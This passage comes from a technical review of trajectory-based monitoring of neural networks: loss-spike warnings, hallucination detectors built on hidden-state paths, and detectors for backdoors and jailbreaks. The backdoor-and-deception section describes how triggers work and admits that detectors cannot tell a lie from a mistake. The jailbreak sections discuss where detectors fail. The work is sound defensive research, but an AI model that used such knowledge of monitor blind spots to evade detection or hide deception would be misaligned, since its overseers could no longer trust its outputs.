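This is the best evidence for the score within one type of network. But changing the optimizer or adding a penalty cannot alter a network before training starts, so these values must describe networks during training and do not test the forecast at initialization. Spectral shaping also lowers the near-unit mass directly, so the lower mass may not be what prevents divergence.

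The benefit of spectral shaping is less certain for normalized models. On ordinary text, it reduced failures from 2 to 0, from 4 to 1 and from 5 to 2 out of 24 runs in three pre-norm models with 25 to 125 million parameters. Failures fell in all three models, but by only two or three runs each. For networks without normalization, the obvious alternative would be to add it, since none of the 130 normalized runs in the main experiment diverged.

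### The shape of the loss curve

In *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation...*, Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026) analyze numbers that engineers already record, not the network itself. They use a method called delay embedding, treating 20 successive values of the loss as the coordinates of one point and shifting by one step to get each next point. A theorem by Floris Takens shows that, under certain conditions, the resulting cloud of points has the same geometry as the motion of the whole system, even though it comes from a single measured quantity.

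Karlov and Kravatskiy summarize the cloud by its dimension. On a curve, doubling the radius around a point roughly doubles the number of neighbours within it, and on a surface it quadruples them. In general, the number grows as $r^d$, where $d$ is the dimension. For each point, let $R$ be the distance to its 20th nearest neighbour and $r$ the distance to a closer one. Apart from a small correction, the estimate is

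$$\hat d \approx \frac{1}{\text{mean of } \log(R/r)},$$

where the mean is over all points and all their closer neighbours.

The estimate excludes neighbours that are close in time, which would be similar simply because the loss changes gradually. In a recurrent network that had learned to trace a figure eight, the estimate from one neuron's activity was close to 1, as expected for a repeating loop. Training does not normally return to the same state, so Takens's theorem gives no guarantee for training runs, and experiments are needed to show whether the estimate is useful for them.

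To answer it, Karlov and Kravatskiy trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 97, a task in which sharp loss spikes are common. They used 16 runs to choose a warning threshold for each measure and 16 new runs to test it. A spike was an increase of at least tenfold over the recent median loss, and a warning counted if it came within the 500 steps before one. These are some of the results on the new runs:

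| Measure | Spikes caught, of 23 | False alarms per 10,000 steps | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest recent loss | 23 | 2.34 | 0.946 |
| Roughness of the loss | 23 | 2.44 | 0.960 |
| Dimension of the loss curve | 22 | 2.44 | 0.949 |
| Lowest recent gradient norm | 22 | 2.34 | 0.917 |
| Lowest attention entropy | 15 | 1.59 | 0.911 |
| Largest attention logit | 4 | 1.70 | 0.645 |

The dimension predicted nearly every spike, but simpler measures did just as well or slightly better. Roughness is the typical size of step-to-step changes in the log loss, divided by the log loss's overall variation in the same window. Even the lowest recent value of the loss predicted all 23 spikes, with slightly fewer false alarms. The success of the loss and the gradient norm fits the explanation of Adam's spikes in which small gradients shrink $v_t$ and increase the effective step size.

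Unlike the tests of Spectral Alignment and the near-unit mass, this one used separate runs to choose and test the threshold, reported false alarms and included strong simple baselines. But all the runs came from one small task with frequent spikes, and good performance there may not carry over to language models. The rate of 2.44 false alarms per 10,000 steps amounts to about two per 8,000-step run, so false alarms were roughly as common as spikes.

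The dimension also did not beat simpler measures at detecting deliberate changes to training. Karlov and Kravatskiy froze layers, removed weights or lowered the learning rate in a small image classifier, and looked for a fall in the dimension of the weight norm's history. This method detected 27 of 28 changes, while a measure of the step-to-step changes in the weight norm detected all 28. A fall in the dimension was also ambiguous. It occurred after they froze layers, when the weight updates became concentrated in fewer directions, but also after they removed half the weights, when the updates spread over more directions.

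### What engineers monitor in large runs

Public accounts of large training runs describe simpler alarms. *K2-V2* (2025), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports on a language model with 70 billion parameters, trained on about 12 trillion tokens in 1.25 million steps. The team tracked the loss and the lengths of the gradient and the weight vector, but only the loss triggered automatic action.

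The alarm looks at the loss over a window of recent steps and requires two conditions at once:

$$\min(\text{loss}) > T_{\min} \quad\text{and}\quad \max(\text{loss}) > T_{\max}.$$

Suppose the window is ten steps long, the lower threshold is 2.2, and the upper threshold is 3. The alarm triggers if the loss jumps to 4 and stays above 2.2 for all ten steps, but not if it falls back to 2 within the window. The lower threshold therefore filters out brief spikes, and the upper one filters out losses that are only slightly raised.

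The K2 Team ran this alarm at two levels. The more sensitive one sent engineers a message. The stricter one, with a longer window and higher thresholds, also stopped the job and restarted it from the last saved checkpoint. One such restart followed a severe spike near step 464,000. The team let training continue through narrow spikes because it usually recovered by itself and restarting uses computing time. They rolled training back after wide spikes because these sometimes reduced the model's performance on later tests. Bai and colleagues also found that spikes range from benign to catastrophic, and that telling them apart remains an open problem.

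The other two measurements were harder to turn into alarms. The gradient norm rose until about the middle of the run and then fell, although it more commonly increases toward the end of training. An alarm with a fixed limit could have gone off during normal progress. The weight norm helped the team respond to suspected stagnation rather than instability. When the learning rate fell below 1 percent of its peak, the weight norm almost stopped changing, and the team suspected that the model had stopped learning. It changed the schedule to hold the learning rate at that level for the rest of the run.

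An earlier method also treats instability after it appears, without requiring anyone to know the cause. When the loss spiked during the training of PaLM, a large language model Google described in 2022, engineers restarted from a checkpoint saved before the spike and skipped the batches of data around it.

Attention logits, the scores that attention computes before softmax, are a more specific signal. In 2023 work cited by Farid and by Qiu and colleagues, Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues reproduced instabilities of large models in small ones and linked one type to growing attention logits. An alarm on these logits can identify that type of failure and a possible place to intervene. But in Karlov and Kravatskiy's test, monitoring the largest attention logit caught only 4 of 23 spikes, probably because most of them had another cause. A run with few attention-logit alarms may therefore still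 be unstable.

It is hard to improve on rollback with an early warning. Rollback loses the computation since the last checkpoint, plus the time needed to confirm the spike and restart. An early warning prevents that loss only if it is right and engineers know what to change. At the false-alarm rate of the small transformers, a run as long as that of K2-V2 would produce about 300 false alarms. Restarting after each one could easily waste more computation than the warnings saved, so they would have to trigger something that takes less computation, such as saving an extra checkpoint.

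Spikes in the K2-V2 run were concentrated in the first 40 percent of training, so another simple baseline is to be more cautious early in a run than later. The K2 Team has released the model's training history, and both roughness and the delay-embedding dimension require only a detailed record of the loss. Researchers could therefore compare both measures with this baseline on a large run without training another model.

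## Detecting false answers and faulty reasoning

A language model can state something false as fluently as something true, an error known as a hallucination. Several detectors look for such errors in the path that hidden states take through the layers or across the tokens. The six detectors of false answers below all learn from examples labelled right or wrong, so they should be compared with an ordinary probe on a single layer and with the probability the model assigns to its own answer. Most also use more layers or tokens than the probe, so a higher score alone doesn't show that the extra information comes from how the hidden states change.

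### Lyapunov Probes

In *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models*, Luan, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that the facts a model knows correspond to stable points among its hidden states, where a small disturbance leaves the answer correct. The hidden states for questions far outside the model's knowledge can also be stable, if the model reliably declines to answer. Hallucinations should then occur mostly in the unstable region between the two.

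Luan and colleagues' detector is a small network that takes as input hidden states $h$ from three layers and a number $\delta$ for the size of a disturbance. Its output $V(h,\delta)$, between 0 and 1, is its confidence that the model can answer correctly. They created disturbances by swapping words for others of the same grammatical class, inserting random tokens, rearranging sentences and adding Gaussian noise to the hidden states. They set $\delta$ to 1 minus the cosine similarity between the original and disturbed states.

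The detector first learns to separate right from wrong on undisturbed inputs. Training then gradually adds a penalty for any confidence that rises with the disturbance:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\ \frac{\partial V(h,\delta)}{\partial \delta}\right)\right].$$

In stability theory, a Lyapunov function is lowest at a fixed point and always falls as the system moves toward that point, like the energy of a ball rolling to rest in a bowl. Together, these two properties prove that the fixed point is stable. Luan and colleagues invert the function so that it peaks at the undisturbed state, and their penalty enforces only the peak, without testing whether a disturbed state moves back. They also measure no Lyapunov exponents or Jacobians, so stability enters only as a constraint on the detector.

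A detector can satisfy this constraint without containing any information about stability. One example is $V(h,\delta) = p(h)\,e^{-\delta}$, where $p(h)$ is an ordinary probe. Its confidence always falls as $\delta$ grows, so the penalty is zero for every language model, stable or not. On undisturbed inputs, it gives the same answers as the ordinary probe. Luan and colleagues report that their detector's average confidence fell smoothly as disturbances grew, from 0.80 to 0.50 for Qwen-3-4B, while ordinary probes fluctuated. The smooth fall confirms that the training worked, but it is not evidence that known facts are stable points.

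They score the detectors by AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision (the share of alarms that are right) against recall (the share of positives found). Random guessing scores about the share of positives in the data, so AUPRC values are not comparable with AUROC or between datasets. These are the results on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, in percent:

| Model | Ordinary probe | Full detector | No penalty | No disturbed inputs | One layer |
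|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 76.0 | 83.1 | 78.1 | 82.4 | 77.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 78.8 | 86.5 | 82.9 | 82.4 | 82.2 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 74.5 | 79.5 | 74.2 | 79.9 | 77.6 |
| Falcon-7B | 63.3 | 65.5 | 62.5 | 65.7 | 60.5 |

The full detector beats the ordinary probe by 5.5 points on average. The lead shrinks to 1.3 points if the penalty is removed, or if the penalty stays but the detector reads only one layer. The penalty is useful, perhaps because it keeps a larger detector from overfitting. Removing the disturbed inputs made a clear difference only for Llama-3-8B, although Luan and colleagues describe drops of 2 to 4 points. This fits poorly with the theory, because the disturbed inputs are the detector's only source of information about how the language model reacts to a disturbance. The penalty can work without them because $\delta$ is one of the detector's inputs.

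The average lead over the ordinary probe was only 1.3 points on three other text benchmarks and 2.0 points on four benchmarks with images. On TriviaQA, the ordinary probe beat the best output-based score by 8 to 25 points, so most of the improvement over output confidence comes simply from reading hidden states.

When Luan and colleagues applied detectors trained on TriviaQA to two other question sets, they scored an average of 14 points lower than detectors trained on those sets. The gap was 5 to 9 points for Llama-2-7B and 18 to 21 for Falcon-7B. Luan and colleagues did not report how well an ordinary probe transfers, so it's unclear whether their penalty improves transfer.

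Researchers could still test the hypothesis about stable facts by applying equal-sized disturbances to questions a model answers correctly and questions it answers incorrectly, then comparing how often the answers change or how large the finite-time exponents are. In a similar test on handwritten digits, Storm and colleagues found more errors where the exponent was large. Even if language models follow the same pattern, a well-learned misconception could be just as stable as a fact.

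### Displacements instead of states

Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, remove the position from the detector's input. They have a model read a question followed by a candidate answer and record how each layer changes each token's vector:

$$d_{t,\ell} = h_{t,\ell+1} - h_{t,\ell}.$$

The subtraction removes whatever stays the same from one layer to the next, including much of the information about which word the token is. A probe that learns to rely on that information can fail on questions with different vocabulary.

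They first tried simple summaries of the path, including its speed $\lVert d_{t,\ell}\rVert$, acceleration, curvature and total length. Speed worked best, but no summary consistently matched the accuracy of choosing the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, even though the researchers used the correct answers to look for the best rule.

They then trained an LSTM to read all the displacements in order, layer by layer and token by token. For Llama 3.1 8B, they trained the LSTM on one of eight multiple-choice or yes/no benchmarks at a time and tested it on the others. On average, the LSTM was 5.7 percentage points more accurate than a linear probe on the middle layer. The advantage ranged from 0.8 points after training on everyday common-sense questions to 11.7 points after training on elementary science questions. Choosing the best layer for the probe would have raised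 the probe's average accuracy by only 1 or 2 points in the three cases they examined.

Two further comparisons help to separate the possible causes. The table gives mean accuracy on benchmarks that the detector had not seen, after training on each of three sets of science questions:

| Detector | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, one layer | 70.5 | 71.0 | 65.1 |
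| Displacements, order ignored | 73.2 | 72.8 | 72.7 |
| Displacements, read in order | 79.3 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
| Full states, read in order | 83.6 | 76.6 | 69.9 |

An LSTM that read full states averaged 76.7 percent, against 77.5 percent for one that read displacements. Most of the advantage over the probe therefore comes from reading many layers and tokens, and subtraction adds less than one point on average. Subtraction did make transfer more even, with a large gain after training on OpenBookQA and a loss after training on ARC-Challenge. When Damirchi and colleagues trained detectors to recognise toxic text and tested them on a second collection, displacements again had a small advantage over full states, averaging 0.7 points across four models and appearing in three of them.

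Order seems to matter more, since the detector that ignored it scored 3.6 to 6.1 points lower. But that detector was also a different kind of network, and it ignored the order of the words as well as the order of the layers. Retraining the LSTM with only the layers shuffled would show how much of the benefit comes from how activity changes from layer to layer.

Displacements also don't remove position as completely as they seem to. Adding them up gives

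$$\sum_{k=0}^{\ell-1} d_{t,k} = h_{t,\ell} - h_{t,0},$$

so a network that keeps a running sum can recover every later state relative to the first one.

### Adding position back

*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) argues that displacement alone leaves the computation ambiguous. Suppose the state is a single number and positive values favour "true". An update of +1 changes the verdict from "false" to "true" if the state was −0.5, but only weakens the "false" verdict if the state was −3. A detector that measures only the update can't distinguish the two cases.

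The study therefore adds two readers of position to the displacement LSTM. The direction reader takes the states of the answer's tokens at six layers, discards the length of each state vector and compresses its direction into eight numbers. The region reader uses only the last token and replaces its position with the nearest of 128 learned reference points, so answers in the same region get the same representation. Both readers limit detail because full states would reintroduce information about wording that displacements help to remove. Together they add only 6.7 percent to the LSTM's parameters.

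The study counts a question as correct only if the right answer scores higher than every wrong one. The next table gives the average over eight reasoning benchmarks and three choices of training benchmark, in percent:

| Model | Best single-layer probe | Displacements alone | Displacements and position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.7 | 66.4 | 74.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.8 | 68.6 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 74.1 | 71.6 | 82.2 |

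Adding position improved all three models by 8 to 14 points. Quadrupling the LSTM's width did not produce the same gain, so the extra parameters don't explain the improvement.

The table also suggests that displacements may not be a good replacement for the probe, because they had no advantage in the two larger models. For Qwen2.5-14B, Damirchi and colleagues had reported that displacements beat the probe by 9 to 17 points on unseen benchmarks. In the newer study, displacements trailed the probe by an average of 11 points after training on ARC-Challenge. The studies used different test sets and chose the probe's layer differently, but neither difference obviously explains so large a gap.

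The study trained the detectors only on reasoning questions but also tested them on factual claims. Three of the four factual tests, called FACTOR, involve picking the true completion from several near-identical ones. On these, the full detector beat displacements alone by 13 to 19 points, but the model's output probability beat the full detector by 5 to 14 points. On VitaminC, which involves judging whether a passage supports a claim, the detector beat output probability by 2 points. Its lead was much larger on the reasoning benchmarks, where it averaged 73.1 percent for Llama, compared with 55.1 percent for output probability.

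*Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) suggests why position might matter. In the middle of a chain of reasoning, the direction that separates paths to true answers from paths to false ones seems to depend on whether the model is planning, recalling a fact or doing something else. A single linear probe for all these cases may therefore fail even if the information is present.

### Divergence between layers

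Badu (2026), in *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)*, uses a simpler measure of motion. After rescaling the states to a common size, Badu computes the cosine distance between neighbouring layers at each generated token:

$$\delta_t^{(\ell)} = 1 - \cos\big(\hat h_t^{(\ell)},\, \hat h_t^{(\ell-1)}\big).$$

The distance is 0 if the direction stays the same and 1 if it turns by a right angle. The detector that produced the main result also uses a summary of the states at all layers and the change in that summary since the previous token, so it isn't purely dynamical.

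On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.755 with Llama-3-8B. The best single-layer probe scored 0.668, and perplexity, a measure of output uncertainty, scored 0.561. A method that generates five answers and compares their meanings scored 0.741 but took about five times as long per token.

The transitions alone scored 0.701 and static features alone 0.672, so the two kinds of information seem to complement each other. Badu tested the detector on 15 percent of the data, or about 123 questions. If half the answers were wrong, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.75 would be about 0.04. The difference between the two scores is smaller than that, and even the lead over the best probe is uncertain. Shuffling the layers lowered the score to 0.583. This would be strong evidence that layer order matters only if Badu retrained the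 detector after shuffling, because a detector trained on ordered layers would fail on shuffled ones anyway.

The score fell by 0.034 on a dialogue benchmark and by at most 0.043 on the other combinations of model and dataset. Badu calls these results zero-shot, which normally means nothing was retrained. But the same detector could not run on both Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B without changes, because Qwen has fewer layers and shorter vectors. The method also cannot be reproduced exactly as written, because one published formula adds a vector of 64 numbers to one with thousands.

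This detector scores text while the model writes it, unlike those from Damirchi and colleagues and from the study on region and direction. It typically raised an alarm within one or two tokens of a factual error. Of the tokens it flagged, 72 percent belonged to false names or other false entities, and it flagged 68 percent of all such tokens.

### Where each update comes from

A layer's update comes partly from attention, which brings in information from the context, and partly from the feed-forward network, which draws on what the model learned in training. In *ICR Probe*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) estimate the balance between the two. They measure how strongly each update points toward the vectors of the other tokens, convert the results into weights that sum to 1, and compute how much these weights differ from the attention weights. A small difference suggests that attention determined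 the update, while a large one suggests that the feed-forward network contributed more.

Averaging over tokens gives one number per layer, and a classifier with about 16,000 parameters uses these numbers to judge whether an answer is false. The classifier never receives the hidden states, so its performance is fairly direct evidence of what can be detected from the updates. In tests on three models and four question sets, it had the highest AUROC in 10 of the 12 combinations. Its AUROC was on average 0.025 higher than that of SAPLMA, a neural-network probe that reads hidden states directly, but on TriviaQA it was lower with two of the models, by 0.054 and 0.033.

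The balance at a single layer alone reached an AUROC of 0.769 on HaluEval, a collection of true and invented answers. HaluEval is a doubtful test, however, because *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* found that always choosing the shorter answer is right 95.9 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues report AUROCs of at least 0.66 on datasets that the classifier had not seen in training, and a smaller average decline than for SAPLMA. Compressing thousands of dimensions into one number per layer may help the classifier generalize by making it harder to memorize vocabulary.

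### Differential equations across tokens

*HD-NDEs* (2025) follows the path from token to token at a single layer, usually the last. Its detector feeds the recorded vectors into a neural differential equation, in which a trained network determines how a hidden variable $z$ changes. In the controlled version,

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = f(t, z)\,\frac{dY}{dt},$$

where $Y$ is a smooth curve through the token vectors. A final classifier reads $z$. The equation belongs to the detector, so its stability or instability would say nothing about the language model.

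The study tested six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on pairs of true and false statements that differ by only a few words, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and its negation. On statements about inventions, the controlled version reached an AUROC of 0.812 for Vicuna-13B, compared with 0.712 for the best probe. The advantage nearly vanished on ordinary question-answering data. On Natural Questions, for example, the scores for the same model were 0.936 and 0.932.

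A likely explanation is that probes usually read the last token. When two statements differ only in the middle and end with the same words, their last vectors are very similar. A detector that reads the whole sentence can still find the difference, whether or not it treats the sentence as motion. The simplest version's score of 0.804 supports this explanation, because that version uses the token vectors only to set a starting value for $z$ and so can't follow the path token by token. However, a linear probe on the key token scored only 0.702, so reading the right token was not enough. Comparing the equation with a small LSTM or an average over tokens would show whether the equation itself improves detection.

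The study's detectors based on differential equations lost less than 0.02 AUROC when trained on statements about companies, facts and cities and tested on statements about inventions. This is an easy test of transfer, because the researchers had produced all four sets of statements in the same way.

### What motion adds once position is known

Displacements are differences between states, so they add no information for a detector that already receives every state. They can only help by making useful patterns easier to learn or by removing distracting detail. In the best-controlled comparison, Damirchi and colleagues used the same network, layers and tokens for both states and displacements, and the average difference was less than one point.

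For practical detectors, which use only part of the record, the answer depends on the task. The study on region and direction trained a version of its detector in which each reader produces a separate prediction. The next table compares the readers' results, in percent, for Llama-3.1-8B after training on ARC-Challenge. The position column shows the better result from the two position readers.

| Test | Position alone | Motion alone | All readers together |
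|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 73.2 | 59.4 | 75.1 |
| Story Cloze (story endings) | 94.8 | 81.6 | 96.1 |
| FACTOR-expert (edited facts) | 69.5 | 40.3 | 57.2 |
| VitaminC (claims and evidence) | 55.9 | 60.3 | 65.0 |

On science questions and stories, adding everything else to the best position reader raises accuracy by at most two points. Some of that gain may come from the other position reader rather than from motion, since the published comparisons don't test the two position readers together without motion. On FACTOR-expert, combining the readers lowered accuracy by 12 points, although that test has only 236 questions.

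The motion reader's advantage seems largest on VitaminC, perhaps only because the reader covers the evidence as well as the answer. The position readers cover only the answer, and whether a claim in this test is right depends on the evidence. Testing a position reader that also covers the evidence would show whether motion matters.

The results on transfer also come mostly from a narrow setting. Damirchi and colleagues and the study on region and direction both gave the model finished answers and asked which was correct. The second study acknowledges that its detector never had to judge an answer in isolation, as a monitor would. Neither study looked for mistakes within the model's own long chains of reasoning.

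### Backdoors and deception

Researchers have also applied path-based detectors to backdoors, which are hidden rules that an attacker plants during training to make a model misbehave whenever a particular trigger appears in the input. *TED++* (2025) builds on an earlier method that treats an image classifier as a dynamical system and tracks which familiar images lie closest to an input at each layer. Normal inputs stay near images of their own class, while images with a trigger start near their true class and move toward the attacker's chosen class in deeper layers. This movement reveals the trigger, so in this case a path is easier to interpret than a single state.

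*Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) looks for triggers in models that generate images from text. It reports that the attention given to each word of the prompt changes differently during generation when the prompt contains a trigger. The study also models the attention maps with a system of equations and uses a Lyapunov function to prove that the system is stable. As with Lyapunov Probes, the proof applies to equations that the researchers chose and doesn't establish that the image model itself is stable.

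These findings do not show that the detectors can identify deception. The detectors learned to separate right answers from wrong ones, and a wrong answer would get the same label whether the model lacked the correct information or had it and answered differently. A suitable test would compare identical false statements from both situations, for example one made as an ordinary mistake and one made after an instruction to lie. A path-based detector would have to tell them apart better than a probe trained on deception does.

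## Detecting unfamiliar and hostile inputs

Detectors that learn from labelled mistakes need examples of what they should catch, so they can't be trained on attacks that don't exist yet. Another kind of detector learns only from normal inputs and flags new ones that look different, which researchers call out-of-distribution. Some of these are harmless, such as a recipe sent to a model that summarises news. Others are hostile, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model do something its developers trained it to refuse.

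### Early attempts with images

Researchers in this field first applied dynamical measures to adversarial images, which an attacker has changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. A small change with a large effect suggests a large Lyapunov exponent. *On Lyapunov exponents and adversarial perturbation* (2018) plotted exponents for 100 pictures of clothing to look for this link. *Analysis on the Nonlinear Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) estimated exponents for 8,733 photographs in 101 classes. It suggests that images with large exponents may lie close to other classes, but it found no clear pattern across classes and could not explain why four images had the largest values.

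Storm and colleagues later mapped ridges along class boundaries where the exponent is large. The exponent is still a poor way to detect hostile inputs. Ordinary images that are hard to classify also lie on a ridge, and an attacker who pushes an image well past the ridge reaches a region where the exponent is small again.

### Building a score from normal texts

For language models, researchers have moved from measuring sensitivity at one input to studying the path an input takes through the layers. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) tests how well a score based on this path detects unusual texts. Computing the score takes three steps.

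The first step reduces the path to nine numbers. Five of them come from the cosine between a token's vectors at neighbouring layers, averaged over all tokens of the text except the last:

$$c_\ell = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\cos\big(h_\ell^{(t)},\,h_{\ell+1}^{(t)}\big).$$

The first five numbers are the mean of $c_\ell$ over the layers, its lowest value, its value at one early layer, the average turn $1-c_\ell$ in the last third of the layers, and the ratio of that average to the average in the first third. Two more describe how the spread among tokens changes with depth. The last two compare the outputs of attention and the feed-forward network, one by direction and one by size.

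In the second step, Saghir computes the nine numbers for 200 to 250 normal texts and records their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The third step measures how far a new text's numbers $z$ lie from that mean:

$$s = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top P\,(z-\mu)}, \qquad P = (\Sigma + 0.001\,I)^{-1}.$$

This Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much normal texts vary in each direction. A larger distance counts as more abnormal. The detector is given no hostile examples, although Saghir used labelled data to choose the nine numbers from 21 candidates.

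Most of the tests used Qwen3-0.6B and four kinds of abnormal text: toxic conversations, jailbreaks, hateful tweets and spam messages. Each had its own normal counterpart, such as ordinary tweets for the hateful ones.

### Scores that detect length

Saghir also tested scores adapted from other trajectory methods. One, Input-D²H, comes from a hallucination detector and combines the spread among tokens with the drift of their average between layers. It reached an AUROC of 0.919 on spam, but the spam messages were more than twice as long as the normal ones, so length may explain part of this result.

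To remove this difference, Saghir sorted the texts into groups of similar length and drew equal numbers of normal and abnormal texts from each group. The table compares the results on development data before and after this matching:

| Abnormal texts | Mean length relative to normal | Input-D²H, raw | Input-D²H, matched | Trajectory distance, raw | Trajectory distance, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
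| Toxic conversations | 2.29 | 0.678 | 0.504 | 0.419 | 0.420 |
| Jailbreaks | 3.27 | 0.836 | 0.455 | 0.765 | 0.850 |
| Hateful tweets | 1.00 | 0.551 | 0.514 | 0.379 | 0.395 |
| Spam | 2.34 | 0.919 | 0.530 | 0.828 | 0.848 |

Input-D²H fell to about chance on spam, and its large losses all occurred where the text lengths had differed. A likely reason is that the average of many tokens drifts less than the average of a few, and the score treats low drift as abnormal, so it would flag long texts just for being long.

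Differences in length can also hide a real signal. Input-TV, which measures how abruptly a text's distance from the reference changes between layers, rose from 0.528 to 0.805 on spam after matching by length. However, only 30 percent of the spam data remained after matching, so these results apply only to lengths at which both spam and normal messages are common.

### Why a distance can rank backwards

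The trajectory distance still worked after matching, but its AUROC was below 0.5 on toxic conversations and hateful tweets, meaning that it tended to rank abnormal texts as more normal than normal ones. On held-out hateful tweets the AUROC was 0.444, with a 95 percent interval of 0.405 to 0.492. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same nine numbers, so they contained useful information that the distance did not capture.

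Saghir explains this by splitting the average squared distance of a group of texts into two parts. Let $\nu$ be the group's centre and $C$ its covariance. Each text's displacement from the reference is its displacement from its own centre plus that centre's displacement from the reference:

$$z-\mu = (z-\nu) + (\nu-\mu).$$

Squaring this produces a cross term, which averages to zero because the displacements $z-\nu$ average to zero. What remains is

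$$\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\big] = \underbrace{(\nu-\mu)^\top P\,(\nu-\mu)}_{\text{centre}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{tr}(PC)}_{\text{spread}}.$$

A group can therefore have a centre farther from the reference and still have smaller distances on average, if its members lie close together.

To illustrate the effect with one number per text, suppose four normal texts have the values −3, −1, 1 and 3, and four hostile ones have −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The reference mean is 0, so the normal texts have a centre term of 0 and a spread term of 5. The hostile texts have a centre term of 1 and a spread term of 1.25, so their mean squared distance is 2.25 instead of 5. The hostile text is farther from zero in only four of the 16 pairs of one hostile and one normal text, for an AUROC of 0.25. Ranking by the value itself, with larger values treated as more hostile, puts the hostile text first in ten pairs, for an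 AUROC of 0.625, because it keeps the sign that distance discards.

Saghir's held-out data follow the same pattern. The table gives the difference between abnormal and normal texts in each term:

| Abnormal texts | Centre | Spread | Mean squared distance | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets | +0.4 | −2.1 | −1.7 | 0.444 |
| Toxic conversations | +0.7 | −2.4 | −1.7 | 0.457 |
| Jailbreaks | +4.1 | −1.1 | +3.0 | 0.657 |
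| Spam | +5.1 | +4.3 | +9.4 | 0.742 |

All four abnormal groups had centres farther from the reference, but the hateful and toxic texts were clustered more tightly than normal ones. Saghir does not identify the cause, but it may be that hateful tweets are a narrow kind of text, while "normal" covers everything else.

To test the role of spread, Saghir moved each abnormal text's numbers away from or toward the abnormal texts' centre until the normal and abnormal texts had equal spread. The AUROC rose from 0.444 to 0.545 on hateful tweets and from 0.457 to 0.572 on toxic conversations. On spam it fell from 0.742 to 0.636, because the wide spread had been helping detection. This confirms that spread affects the ranking, but the adjustment needs labels, so it can't fix a deployed detector.

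The identity is also about averages, while AUROC compares individual texts. In the example, equalizing the spread moves the hostile values to −2, 0, 2 and 4. Their mean squared distance is 6, above the normal texts' 5, but the AUROC reaches only 0.5.

Reversing the score would not solve the problem either, because it would raise the result for hateful tweets to 0.556 but lower the results for jailbreaks to 0.343 and for spam to 0.258. Someone facing an unknown attack cannot tell which direction is right.

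### Where the score worked

The distance detected jailbreaks and spam in the development data, with matched AUROCs of about 0.85. On held-out texts from the same sources, the AUROC fell to 0.742 for spam and 0.657 for jailbreaks. The jailbreak result is inconclusive because matching left only 18 texts per class, and the interval runs from 0.488 to 0.853. The result also depends on how the distance weights its directions, since an unweighted distance gives an AUROC of 0.421. The jailbreaks and their normal counterparts also came from different collections, so the score may reflect differences between the collections rather than between jailbreaks and normal texts.

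The backward ranking recurred on two new sources. Saghir fixed the method before processing the test data and obtained 0.467 on toxic online comments and 0.435 on ironic tweets, both clearly below chance. An earlier sample of the comments had been inconclusive. Across five models with up to 4 billion parameters, results on the four original tasks stayed on the same side of chance in 19 of 20 cases. But on ten other data sets, including prompt injections and changes of news topic, the distance scored above chance on five and was inconclusive on the other five. Backward rankings are therefore a risk only in some comparisons.

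A simpler score that ignores the path often did better. It averages the last layer's vectors over the text and measures the distance to the ten most similar normal texts. On held-out spam it reached 0.891, against 0.742 for the trajectory distance. On six data sets of news topics and user requests that were not used to choose the nine numbers, it scored higher every time, averaging 0.75 against 0.56. Both scores tended to rate toxic conversations as more normal than the normal texts, and the simpler score did so more strongly, at 0.302. The trajectory distance had its clearest advantage on the development jailbreaks, which had been used to select its features.

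### Jailbreaks that change character between layers

Other researchers make stronger claims for paths. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) finds a prompt's nearest neighbours among a fixed set of benign prompts and tracks how their ranking changes from layer to layer. It reports that a jailbreak can resemble a malicious request at some layers and an ordinary question at others, switching between the two several times. The results of a single-layer detector would then depend on the layer chosen, and the best layer would vary with the model and the attack.

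*What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) converts each prompt token's vector at a chosen layer into a probability distribution over the next token. It then calculates the distribution's entropy, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely. The paper hypothesizes that the rise and fall of entropy along the prompt separates harmful prompts from benign ones better than the average entropy does. The method needs no training. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) compares harmful and benign prompts at every layer of eight models and finds consistent differences, including in the size of the vectors.

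These results make it plausible that jailbreaks disturb the computation in a recognisable way, but the differences could also come from the length or style of the prompts. Jailbreaks often contain long role-play instructions, and in Saghir's data they were over three times as long as the benign prompts. To attribute a pattern to the attack itself, researchers need to compare jailbreaks with benign prompts that are equally long and elaborate.

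### Reading the answer layer by layer

A lens makes the path easier to interpret. It decodes a vector $h$ from inside the model into a probability for every possible next token:

$$Q = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(Lh+b)\big),$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix the model itself uses to produce its output scores and norm is its final normalization. The logit lens leaves $h$ unchanged, with $L$ equal to the identity and $b$ to zero. A trained lens learns $L$ and $b$ so that its prediction at each layer comes close to the model's final one.

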